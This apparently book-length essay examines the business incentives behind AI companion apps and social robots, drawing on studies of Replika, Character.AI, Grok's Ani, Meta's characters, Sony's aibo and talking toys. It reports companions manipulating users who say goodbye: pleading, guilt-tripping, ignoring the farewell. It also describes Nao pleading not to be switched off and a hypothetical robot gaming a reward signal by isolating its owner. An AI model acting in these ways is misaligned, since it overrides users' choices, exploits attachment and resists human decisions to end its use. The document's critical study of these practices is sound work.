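Replika, which launched in 2017, lets anyone chat for free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists the more intimate features that a paid subscription added, including voice calls and a choice of relationship, such as friend, mentor, partner or spouse. The subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Users could also buy changes to the companion's looks and personality. About half of all users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika.

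*Strengthening Bonds Or Selling Solitude?* (Jain, 2026) describes companion apps that keep track of users' past conversations, preferences and important dates. These memories make the companion more enjoyable to talk to and harder to leave. An app that sends the first message, perhaps a good-morning greeting, can also bring users back on days when they hadn't thought of opening it.

Digital Magazin's *KI-Companion-Apps 2026* reports that Replika has over 40 million registered users but only about 500,000 paid subscriptions, or roughly one for every eighty users. The users who commit the most money may also be the most attached. When De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users through Reddit, those with lifetime subscriptions felt closer to their companions than those who paid by the month or year. On average, participants rated the relationship above one with a close friend but below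 one with a close family member. People who join a Replika forum are probably keener than most users, but a company that relies on subscriptions depends on these users.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that 11 to 20 per cent of people, depending on the data, say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, and that over half do so on some apps after longer conversations. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told the Gazette that the goodbye is a tempting moment for any company whose app earns money from engagement, because it signals that the user is about to leave.

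In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each. In every conversation, they exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot, then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list. Two people sorted the replies and agreed almost perfectly on which were manipulative. The abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", but no customers took part, and only the chatbots' replies came from real products.

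The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. Flourish, a mental health and wellbeing app, produced none. The study's headline average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31 per cent.

In about a third of the manipulative replies, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it pleaded ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), demanded an answer, or hinted at something worth staying for. In some, the character grabbed the user by the arm and said the user wasn't going. In a few, it carried on as if the user had said nothing.

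The farewell study treats these replies as default behaviour because they appeared after only four exchanges, and it sees Flourish as evidence that an app's purpose affects how it behaves. This is plausible, but Flourish is only one app. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a clingy reply could come from how someone wrote the character.

Chai had selected replies to keep users talking, yet it had the lowest rate of the five commercial companions. Selecting for long conversations apparently doesn't have to produce a companion that begs. However, the researchers reached Chai through a programming interface, which may not apply the same selection as the app.

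### What the replies do to people

To measure the effects, the researchers built their own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Each received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes. Those who stayed earned a little extra, but they didn't know this beforehand.

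In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the two experiments with the audit.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time until the person left | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
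| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Companion pleads to be needed | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Companion demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hint of something still to come | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Companion refuses to let go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Companion ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies used two tactics.)

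Every tactic kept people longer. The widely repeated claim that manipulation raised engagement up to 14-fold refers to the number of messages after the hint "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." That multiple is large because hardly anyone answered the neutral farewell, and the hint added only about 80 seconds. Some of its effect came from the wording, since anyone who wanted to hear the one more thing had to write back.

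In a further experiment with 1,160 participants, those who received the hint after a 15-minute chat scored 68 out of 100 for curiosity, against 52 for those who received a plain farewell. Enjoyment was about the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain why people stayed. The hint worked just as well after a five-minute chat, so its effect didn't depend on an established relationship.

Angry participants sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which suggests that they complained quickly and left. One participant, whose companion had grabbed them by the arm, asked, "Are you threatening me?" When the researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even though the chatbot had just ignored their wishes.

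These participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes and were doing paid work. The researchers found no sign that guilt made them stay, but guilt might matter a lot to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

### More minutes and fewer months

A person who feels manipulated may still answer the app but cancel later. Only three of the five tactics raised the intention to quit, although the abstract reads as if they all did. Pleading and physical restraint also made people more likely to speak badly of the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued.

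Clingy goodbyes could reduce both usage and revenue, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user spends 30 minutes a day with her companion and has a 10 per cent chance each month of leaving for good, so she stays ten months on average. If the companion's clingy goodbyes add one minute a day, or about 3 per cent, but also raise her monthly chance of leaving to 11 per cent, she stays 9.1 months on average. Her total time with the app falls by 6 per cent and her subscription payments by 9 per cent.

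A short A/B test would probably still lead the company to conclude that the clingy goodbye worked. With 1,000 such users in each group, a seven-day test would show the extra minutes at once, but only about 27 departures with the clingy goodbye and 24 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Hinting at something still to come kept people longest and didn't raise their intention to quit. About half of the tactics found in the audit were of kinds that did, so many apps were probably risking customers for very little benefit. A company that measured both effects would drop the pleading and keep the hint. Customers who punish only the manipulation they notice may therefore push companies towards subtler methods.

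That strategy also has limits. De Freitas (2026) reports, in the summary of a talk with the same title as the study, that people who sense manipulative intent become less responsive to curiosity. A user may fall for "one more thing" at first but soon recognise the tactic. The experiments tested each reply only once, and they measured what people said about quitting, not whether customers of a real app quit.

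### Replika's change of February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere without warning them. Companions that had returned a user's advances now answered with lines such as "let's change the subject".

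This created a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that lets them compare people before and after it. A regulator had set the date, so a gradual shift in users' moods is unlikely to explain a jump on that day. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts made in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone and emotion.

| Posts on the forums | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
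|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.1%) | 321 (3.3%) |
| Posts with terms linked to mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The forums showed no similar turn in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. The software often mislabelled posts, though. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled sad, they found explicit sadness in 65. In 40 of the 100, the writer was sad about losing the companion altogether. Some of the apparently joyful posts were jokes about how oddly the companions now behaved.

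Some of the anger can be explained without attachment, since customers who have paid for a year and lose a feature in February will ask for their money back. But Reddit users described themselves as "in crisis", and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Free users, who had never had the erotic feature, complained that their companions' personalities had changed. These reactions look more like grief than a billing dispute. However, they come from people who chose to post, so they don't show how many other customers were relieved, were indifferent or had left.

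To test the cause more directly, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Users rated how much they would mourn the old companion at 51 out of 100 if it turned cold, compared with 8 if nothing changed. The rating fell to 39 if they had the option to bring back the original. In another experiment, people imagined that their companion had become more capable and could now love more than 600 other users at the same time. They agreed that this was a technical improvement but still rated their expected mourning at 40.

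On 24 March 2023, Replika's parent company, Luka, let only people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version, with the erotic feature restored. The company seems to have judged that its existing customers wanted their old companions back and that newer users would not miss a version they had never used.

Users' attachment is valuable to a company because a rival can copy an app's features but can't offer the same companion and shared past. Attachment also makes the product hard to change. A companion that became franker after an update might feel cold to someone used to easy agreement, as GPT-5 did to many users of GPT-4o. A company may therefore hesitate to correct excessive flattery even after recognising the problem, and its most loyal customers may be the ones who object.

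### Ani and Meta's characters

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the idea of a devoted companion further. According to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*, Musk announced companions for his chatbot Grok on 14 July 2025. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reports that they came with the SuperGrok subscription and that one of them, an animated young woman called Ani, could become sexually explicit.

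People know about Ani's instructions from copies posted online, not from xAI. baoyu's *xAI Ani System Prompt* describes her as a 22-year-old with a small-town childhood, a dog called Dominus and a liking for people with "nerdy" passions. TechDevNotes' *Grok Companion Ani* describes her as "extremely jealous and possessive" and in a "codependent relationship" with the user. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* later reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several personas, including Ani. That report makes written instructions of this sort credible, but it doesn't confirm every line of the earlier copies.

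According to CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, an article by a software vendor, Ani also has an affection score that runs from −10 to +15 depending on how the user treats her, and she turns cold when the user is rude. Sycophantic products usually try to win the user's approval, but Ani also gives the user a reason to win hers, as a video game does with points. A companion that can be offended can still keep people coming back. It may seem more real than one that praises everything, and its praise may seem worth more.

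If the copied instructions are accurate, Ani's possessiveness was a deliberate choice, not a by-product of training. The farewell study suggests it may have been a poor choice, since pleading and possessive replies most increased people's desire to quit. But Ani's subscribers chose her, and they might enjoy jealousy that a random sample of Americans found repellent. At least one reporter did not enjoy it, as the full title of Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* continues "and I've never felt so uncomfortable".

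Meta let people create their own characters, so its main decision was what to allow. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set these rules, and Dawn carried the report as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with a child and the generation of false medical information.

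The document permits such conversations but doesn't require them, and it doesn't show how often they took place. The permission still matters because Meta trained its characters for engagement, which can make romance more common if it holds users' attention.

Reuters also reported, citing two people, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, scolded product managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions and was displeased that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. The blogger kermit (2025) copied the passage in *Today's Articles (19/8/2025)*. The two people are unnamed, but their account fits the fall in preachy replies that Meta's engineers reported. If an executive complains only that chatbots are boring, his staff have to work out which restrictions he wants loosened, since needless lectures can make a chatbot boring, but so can refusing to flirt with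 a fourteen-year-old.

US senator Josh Hawley complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025) that Meta made retractions only after its chatbot rules became public. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta then limited teenagers to characters for education and creativity, and blocked their access to others such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". A spokeswoman conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new limits interim.

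Teenagers are a large part of this market. Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI companions, though many had presumably done no more than try one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12 per cent had used companions for emotional or mental health support.

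### Company for people who are lonely

AI companions seem to make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reviews an experiment in which talking to one reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about risks, cites work by De Freitas and colleagues that found a similar benefit and linked it to users feeling heard.

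Comparing a chatbot with a stranger sets a low bar, though a fair one for someone who has nobody else to talk to late at night. In another study from the same review, people who texted a randomly assigned human peer every day became less lonely than people who texted a companion chatbot. The comparison probably favoured the humans, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The result still suggests that a real acquaintance offers something extra, perhaps the chance to meet that person's friends.

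Longer use looks less favourable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through reduced contact with people. Other explanations are possible, since people may turn to companions because their friendships are failing. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) describes the wider research as mixed. Companions can relieve loneliness for an evening, but heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and deepen loneliness, especially in people who already have little support. Isolated people may therefore be at the greatest risk of harm, even though they may also benefit most from a companion.

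AI may sometimes displace human contact for reasons that have little to do with affection. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied people who gave up general AI assistants for two weeks. Most had used them mainly for work and other practical tasks. Participants who gave up the assistants became less lonely than a control group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they started using AI again. Some had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given the assistant. A companion app could displace people in the same way while also comforting the user, and a test of the user's mood straight after a chat would detect only the comfort.

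Defenders of companions also argue that adults should be free to choose them. People read romances and play games that nobody considers good for them, and a companion may suit someone whose disability makes ordinary social life difficult. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* adds that a well-designed companion could increase a person's autonomy or help her handle human relationships. The distress after Replika's update supports part of this argument, since removing a companion for everyone's protection hurt people who had wanted it.

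But the freedom to choose a companion app includes the freedom to leave it. An app that begs users to stay or tricks them into staying works against a choice they have just made, so the argument for letting adults have companions doesn't justify manipulative goodbyes. It also doesn't justify the rules Meta had for children. Flourish's replies suggest that an app can provide company and still let users leave.

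### Downloads, revenue and a bankruptcy

By July 2025, companion apps had passed 220 million downloads and users had spent about $221 million on them, Jain reports, citing the analytics firm Appfigures. That is roughly a dollar per download. The top tenth of the apps took 89 per cent of the revenue. Digital Magazin adds that the number of apps has grown by more than 60 per cent since 2024. With so many competitors and so little revenue per download, developers have a strong incentive to find the few people who will pay and to keep them.

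Character.AI's maker filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026, although the app had 20 to 28 million monthly users by Digital Magazin's count. Chapter 11 is an American bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision. In the filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company says it has "a large and engaged user base" and attributes its lack of cash to high costs, along with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators.

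RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.ai was once valued at $1 billion and that its filing lists assets of $50 million to $100 million. The company had settled five cases over harm to teenagers earlier in the year, and had stopped users under 18 from holding back-and-forth conversations with its characters. Lawsuits and new rules for companion services were changing these products faster than customers' complaints had.

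Many users were still on Character.AI when it filed for bankruptcy, so the bankruptcy doesn't show that users punished it for manipulating them. Every chatbot message costs money to generate, so a free user who talks for hours can raise engagement figures while losing the company money. The lawsuits came mainly from families and state governments, which had suffered or seen harms that daily usage figures don't measure.

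*An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's announcement, says that it will close the platform if it finds no suitable buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, and that Character.AI expected a sale by late November or early December. Character.AI's privacy policy allows it to disclose users' chat transcripts and voice recordings in connection with a sale, so what users told their favourite characters could pass to a company they did not choose.

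## Robot pets, home robots and talking toys

A robot pet stays in its owner's home even if its maker shuts down, whereas Character.AI's characters would vanish from people's phones if the company closed. Because the robot is a physical product, its maker has to persuade someone to spend a large sum before any attachment exists, and often charges a fee to keep the robot working once the attachment has formed. The robot can also use touch, gaze and movement to win affection, which a chatbot on a phone can't.

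Sony's aibo is a robot dog about 30 centimetres long. Sony sold an earlier line of AIBO dogs from 1999 to 2006 and launched the current model in 2018. It charges separately for the dog and its online service, and the manual explains in detail how the dog responds to its owner.

### What a robot dog costs

Sony's new Aibo robot dog cost ¥198,000 before tax at launch, according to Japan Today's *Sony starts taking preorders for new version of Aibo robot dog*. Buyers had to pay another ¥90,000 for three years of cloud service, which runs on Sony's computers. Sony's *Help Guide* says the service stores what the dog has learned, backs up its data and supplies new software. An owner who wants to "raise" the dog needs at least the basic plan.

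The technology site Notebookcheck lists the Japanese prices for a limited edition in 2024. For comparison, the table adds today's 10 per cent sales tax to the launch prices.

| Item | At launch | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | ¥217,800 | ¥272,800 |
| Basic cloud plan, three years | ¥99,000 | ¥99,000 |
| Care plan, three years | – | ¥59,400 |

A buyer in 2024 who took both plans paid ¥431,200 over three years, less than two-thirds of it for the robot dog itself. Paying monthly for the basic plan cost 19 per cent more than paying for it in a single payment.

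In the United States, the price of Sony's robot dog includes the first three years of service. After that, owners pay any fees for continued service "if offered", according to a footnote in Sony Electronics (2024). American buyers therefore do not know when they buy the dog whether service will continue after three years or what it will cost.

In a Literary Hub excerpt from her 2021 book *The New Breed*, Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points to the risk that the later fee will reflect what a household will pay to keep its companion "alive" rather than the cost of the servers.

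The two amounts could differ a lot. Suppose the servers cost Sony ¥1,000 a month for each dog. Someone who has just bought a dog would pay up to ¥2,000 a month for the service, but an owner who has lived with hers for three years would pay up to ¥8,000 rather than lose it. Sony could charge her ¥7,000 without losing her to a cheaper rival, because she wants the dog she already has. She would have been better protected if, before she became attached, she had agreed on a price for all the later years.

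The Japanese prices don't show this. Between the launch and 2024, the robot's price rose by 25 per cent before tax, while the three-year fee stayed the same. A company that still wants new customers has a reason to treat existing ones decently, since buyers can read about the fees before they choose a dog.

Darling compares robot companions to real pets. Americans spend $29 billion a year on veterinary care for their pets. They pay more because they love the animals, and few of them call the bill exploitation if the treatment works. Unlike a vet, though, a robot maker can design the companion to make its owner love it.

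### Petting as a reward

aibo has touch sensors on its head, back and jaw and under its paws. It also has cameras, microphones and 22 joints, including those in its ears and tail. Sony tells owners that the dog treats a stroke on the head or back, or under the chin, as a compliment. It responds in the same way to a smile, or to phrases such as "good boy" and "I love you". A tap on the back counts as a scolding, and "bad dog" produces a sad reaction.

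According to *Using the head sensor of AIBO*, Sony's instructions for an earlier model, owners praised the dog by pressing its head sensor towards the back and scolded it by pressing the sensor forwards. Praise made the dog do more of whatever it was doing, and scolding made it do less.

Training a robot dog with its owner's praise is similar to training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, but the feedback comes from a single household. An owner who praises barking has to live with a dog that barks, whereas one ChatGPT customer's preference for flattery can change the advice that another customer receives.

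aibo can't speak, so it can't tell the woman with the dog coats that her shop is an inspired idea. (It might make a good model for the coats.) What it can exaggerate is how much it cares about her. Sony's *aibo's desires and emotions* says the dog looks delighted when someone compliments it and sad when there is nobody to play with. The manual also lists a "desire for your affection", which makes the dog approach its owner, perform tricks to get attention and whimper when left alone.

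The designers of the robot dog aibo planned how it would draw people towards it. Japanese engineering slides from ROSCon JP (2018), a conference on robot software, divide the space around aibo into three zones. Within five metres, it detects a person. Within three metres, the aim is for the dog and the person to move closer together, and within a metre and a half they can interact.

Groove X, another Japanese company, relies even more on touch. Its Lovot is a soft, warm robot on wheels that does no housework and is designed to make people want to pick it up.

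Sony did not make every aibo as obedient and affectionate as possible. Sony's *aibo's personality* says that the owner's treatment can make the dog "clingy", so that it seeks company and plays a lot, or "wild", so that it pays little attention to others. Fortune (2018) noted that the dog sometimes disobeys commands. Because aibo had few useful functions, the magazine considered its personality its advantage over voice assistants and other robots.

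A robot pet's affection may be more convincing if the robot sometimes disobeys. Psychologists have found that people are especially likely to see unexpected or rebellious behaviour as a sign that a machine acts on its own. If a robot dog sometimes ignores its owner, it appears to have chosen to come when it does, rather than responding like a remote-controlled toy. Ani's coldness towards rude users may work in the same way.

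According to Sony's *aibo's growth and change*, the robot dog takes about three years to mature, depending on how its owner treats it. The first cloud subscription also lasts three years, so owners decide whether to renew at about the time the dog has grown up. This timing is convenient for Sony, though it may be a coincidence.

Sony has long advertised its robot dogs as friends. Its *AIBO Brochure* promised that an earlier model would become "your best friend" and said it had an "inherent desire to entertain". A later Sony brochure (2005) said that AIBO "touches your heartstrings, wirelessly". Even the current manual says that aibo has its own desires and emotions, as humans and animals do.

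An owner can check only how the dog behaves. *Aibo the robot dog will melt your heart with mechanical precision* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018) reported that Aibo responded to petting and scolding, though its noisy motors spoiled the effect. The review also warned that affectionate robots could manipulate people in unfamiliar ways. Sony's claim about personality would need a longer test, in which two households raised identical dogs differently for a year and strangers then tried to tell which was which.

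### What roboticists expected the market to reward

The idea that home robots would have to please people to sell is older than aibo. *Is your robot really friendly?*, a 1998 opinion piece in the journal *Industrial Robot*, argued that the market for service robots would not develop unless the robots were friendly. Its example was a robot carer that would rent for $500 a month and would cook, clean, chat and offer an arm to lean on. Breazeal (2005), in *Designing Socially Intelligent Robots*, also linked the new market to social design, arguing that ordinary consumers wanted more from a personal robot than useful work.

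In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted several generations of household robots, each with a more powerful computer. The second would learn from built-in signals that rewarded it for finishing a job quickly, for example, and penalised it for breaking something. The third would also simulate people's feelings and preferences. If asked why there were candles on the table, it could answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner.

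Moravec also expected commercial success to bring competition and better robots, but he did not claim in this essay that competition would select the robots that pleased their owners most. The customers he described were factories and other businesses that cared about reliability. They wanted robots that could go six months without a serious mistake, and rejected ones that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over someone's foot.

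David Levy, who wrote *Love and Sex with Robots*, came closer to describing today's training methods. He predicted that buyers would choose a robot's personality much as they order goods online, TechRadar's *Will you take this robot to have and to hold?* reports. They could decide whether it was funny, emotional or conservative, along with its hair colour. The New Atlantis' *Till Malfunction Do Us Part*, a critical review of the book, explains what would happen after the purchase:

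1. The robot tries a way of behaving towards its owner.
2. It scans the owner for a measure of love.
3. If the reading is high, it treats the strategy as a success.
4. If the reading is low, it tries something else.

Levy's measure of love is a reward signal, and like other proxies, it can be gamed. If the readings are highest on evenings when the owner's friends have cancelled, the robot could raise its score by discouraging her from seeing them, perhaps by acting upset whenever she makes plans. According to *Ethics of robot sex*, Levy thought that users might eventually prefer these machines to human suitors. That preference would help sales whether it came from the robot's charm or from the loss of other company.

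In *Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy*, Borenstein and Arkin say market forces and customer demand are among the reasons companies may build robots people can love. They argue that if companies are going to build such robots, somebody should study the effects beforehand and prevent the harm. They don't decide whether the robots are acceptable, and they don't present sales figures.

Borenstein and Arkin think a body makes the risks greater because a robot shares a room with its owner and can hold her hand, pat her shoulder or hug her. Designers sometimes, but not always, intend the attachment that follows. Borenstein and Arkin mention reports that American soldiers became attached to bomb-disposal robots, which nobody had designed to be lovable. A company therefore can't prevent attachment altogether just by leaving out appealing features such as big eyes.

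They suggest that someone who finds relationships difficult because of shyness, a disability or bad experiences might reasonably prefer a robot, and that having this option could increase her freedom. But they add that makers would presumably never program the robot to leave her, which might affect how she deals with people who can leave. She may also believe that the robot is happy to see her, which raises the question of whether it deceives her.

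Borenstein and Arkin also suggest that a robot that could never reject its owner might seem less realistic and less satisfying. If so, making a robot agree to everything would reduce its appeal. Buyers might prefer a robot that seemed to have a will of its own, though such a robot would not necessarily be more honest with them.

Sales of robot dogs only modestly support the idea that the market rewards charm. The German broadcaster DW reports that Sony sold about 150,000 of the original AIBOs in Japan before it stopped production in 2006, when price wars were hurting its main electronics business. The current model sold 20,000 in its first six months, according to Japan Today's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy aibo* (2026), but Sony has never published a total sales figure. A robot with few practical uses can evidently find buyers at a high price, but it must also earn enough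 for its maker to keep producing it. Sony has now twice decided to stop selling its robot dog in Japan.

### The robot that asked to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how little a robot has to do before people treat it as more than an appliance. They ran the study at the University of Duisburg-Essen with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The analysis included 85 participants, nearly all students, with an average age of 23.

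Each participant spent about ten minutes alone with Nao, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. They believed they were helping to improve its software, but an experimenter in another room was choosing Nao's replies from a script.

Nao was chatty with about half the participants. It joked about eating a pizza as big as itself and said it was looking forward to its birthday. With the others, it was polite but businesslike, and it recorded each answer and moved on.

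A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. With half of each group, Nao cried "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was afraid of the dark that would follow.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, though with groups of this size the true effect could plausibly be between about 13 and 42 points. Most people who heard the plea still switched the robot off, but a single scripted outburst clearly changed what some of them did.

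The 13 participants who left Nao on gave various reasons. Some felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, feared making a mistake or noted that they had a choice.

The instruction was also ambiguous. Participants rated it 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). Some may have switched Nao off because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, so the plea might work better at home, where nobody is giving instructions.

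Those who did switch the robot off took longer if it had objected, but the pattern was not what the researchers had predicted.

| Nao's manner | Nao's response to the offer | Average time before switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | objected | 6.2 seconds |
| Chatty | said nothing | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike | objected | 14.4 seconds |
| Businesslike | said nothing | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional plea from a businesslike robot surprised people. Switch-off times in that group also varied widely, so a few very slow participants may have raised the average. The chatty manner had no clear effect on whether people left the robot on, but it made them like Nao more, and people who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards.

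Ten minutes of jokes made Nao more likeable, but only the plea measurably protected it from being switched off. A company that cared only about keeping its robot on would therefore make it plead. But pleading might drive customers away later, as with companion apps that beg users to stay, and this experiment could not test that because it ended after one session.

The objection made no clear difference to how long people hesitated if they had strongly negative views of robots or little enthusiasm for technology. It made people with more favourable views, who are presumably more likely to buy a robot, hesitate longer.

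Earlier experiments, which Horstmann and colleagues review, show that people can feel for a robot and still mistreat it:

- In one, people took three times as long to switch off a robot that had made agreeable, intelligent suggestions during a game they played together.
- Another repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot in place of the human victim. Every participant gave it the maximum shock of 450 volts, though many were uncomfortable. In the version with a human victim used for comparison, 40 per cent went that far.
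- People who watched a video of someone torturing Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, became physically agitated and said they were concerned for it.
- When experimenters told participants to smash a small, insect-like robot with a hammer, all of them did. Most giggled or laughed as they hit it.

Sympathy for a robot, then, often isn't strong enough to stop people from following instructions. But nobody is telling an owner at home to switch her robot off or cancel its subscription, and the payments continue if she does nothing.

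Darling retells the legal scholar Woody Hartzog's imagined case of Rocco, a robot vacuum cleaner that looks up at its family with big, sad eyes and asks them to buy a software upgrade. Rocco can make refusal feel unkind without deceiving them about what the upgrade does, and the family may not even mind. Darling points out that adults sometimes choose to let a product influence them because they think it does them good. For example, an early Fitbit activity tracker displayed a flower that grew as its owner walked more, and people who wanted more exercise had reason to welcome it.

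The Fitbit flower and the vacuum cleaner both appeal to people's instinct to look after something. The Fitbit owner wanted to walk more before she saw the flower, but the family that owned Rocco, the vacuum cleaner, may not have wanted an upgrade until it prompted them to get one.

### When the service ends

In March 2019, the talking home robot Jibo told its owners that the servers it depended on would soon shut down, and then it danced, according to *Jibo, the social robot that was supposed to die* (Carman, 2020). Owners were devastated and began to plan for its death. More than a year later, Jibo was still working, and the company NTT Disruption had taken it over.

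Having the robot break the news was considerate in a way, since a letter from the company would have been colder. But owners heard about a business decision in the voice they had grown fond of, which may have made the news harder to bear.

The original AIBO was less dependent on its maker. Its behaviour software was on a removable memory stick, so even after Sony stopped selling the dog, it could keep working until something broke. DW reports that Sony ended repairs and customer service in July 2014, about eight years after production stopped.

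The current aibo needs parts and servers. Sony's *Warranty card and follow-up services* says the company keeps essential parts for seven years after discontinuing the product, and repairs dogs only during that time. Resetting a dog permanently erases its memories and everything it has learned.

In the summer of 2026, Sony announced that it would stop selling its robot dog aibo in Japan once stock ran out. Technical support, spare parts and cloud plans will continue, according to Japan Today. Kyodo News' *Sony to end sales of aibo dog robot in Japan* (2026) adds that sales in the United States will continue, and that aibo has been popular with older people and those who can't keep pets. One owner wrote online that they had been "in a daze" since the announcement, though the owners' dogs still worked.

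The end of sales also makes it less risky for Sony to raise the fee. While Sony was looking for new Japanese buyers, a sharp increase would have put them off. Once the last dog is sold, the remaining Japanese customers will already own one. Sony may still keep the fee as it is, because it has American buyers to think about and a reputation to protect for its other products. A start-up with only one product would have less to lose by raising the price, and if it ran out of money, it might not be able to keep the servers running, whatever it charged.

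### When a parent buys and a child plays

An aibo owner usually chooses, pays for and lives with the robot dog, but with a talking toy, a parent pays and a child forms the attachment. When Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing, parents had to prepare their children for the day when its talking robot, Moxie, would stop answering.

The maker of a talking toy has to please both the parent who pays for it and the child who plays with it. The parent may want a toy that teaches something and stops at bedtime, while the child may want one that always agrees to another game. The company can record how long the child plays, but the parent decides whether to renew the subscription and may hear very little of what the toy says.

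In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG reported that some AI toys it had tested acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to go. One of them, a teddy bear called Kumma, also discussed sexual subjects and gave advice on where to find knives. Its maker, FoloToy, suspended sales, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. The tests did not measure how often children heard replies like these.

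A clingy toy could annoy the parent who pays for it, who may put a talking bear in a cupboard if it protests every night at bedtime. But a child's attachment to the bear can also keep the parent subscribed. Suppose a parent thinks the bear's service is worth $5 a month, and the company raises the fee to $10. She would otherwise cancel, but she may pay the extra $5 to avoid explaining to her four-year-old why the bear has stopped talking.

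Owners may object less to praise than to clinginess. A toy that calls every drawing a masterpiece pleases the child and may also please the parent, who is glad to see the child happy. If the praise becomes a problem, neither is likely to complain to the manufacturer.

Companies can also use a toy to sell things to the child who plays with it. Darling imagines a company adding "Happy Meal" to the vocabulary of a robot that helps children learn to read. A parent would recognise the same words on a poster as an advertisement, but might never hear a toy say them in the child's bedroom. Campaigners have already persuaded the US Federal Trade Commission to act against targeted advertising in children's online content, and Darling expects them to watch robots too.

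With care robots for older people, too, the buyer may not be the person the robot serves. The robot carer described in *Industrial Robot* was to serve a housebound person, whom the article called its "employer", but a daughter or a care home might sign the contract. If the company tried only to satisfy the daughter, the robot might report that her father was happy when he was actually bored.

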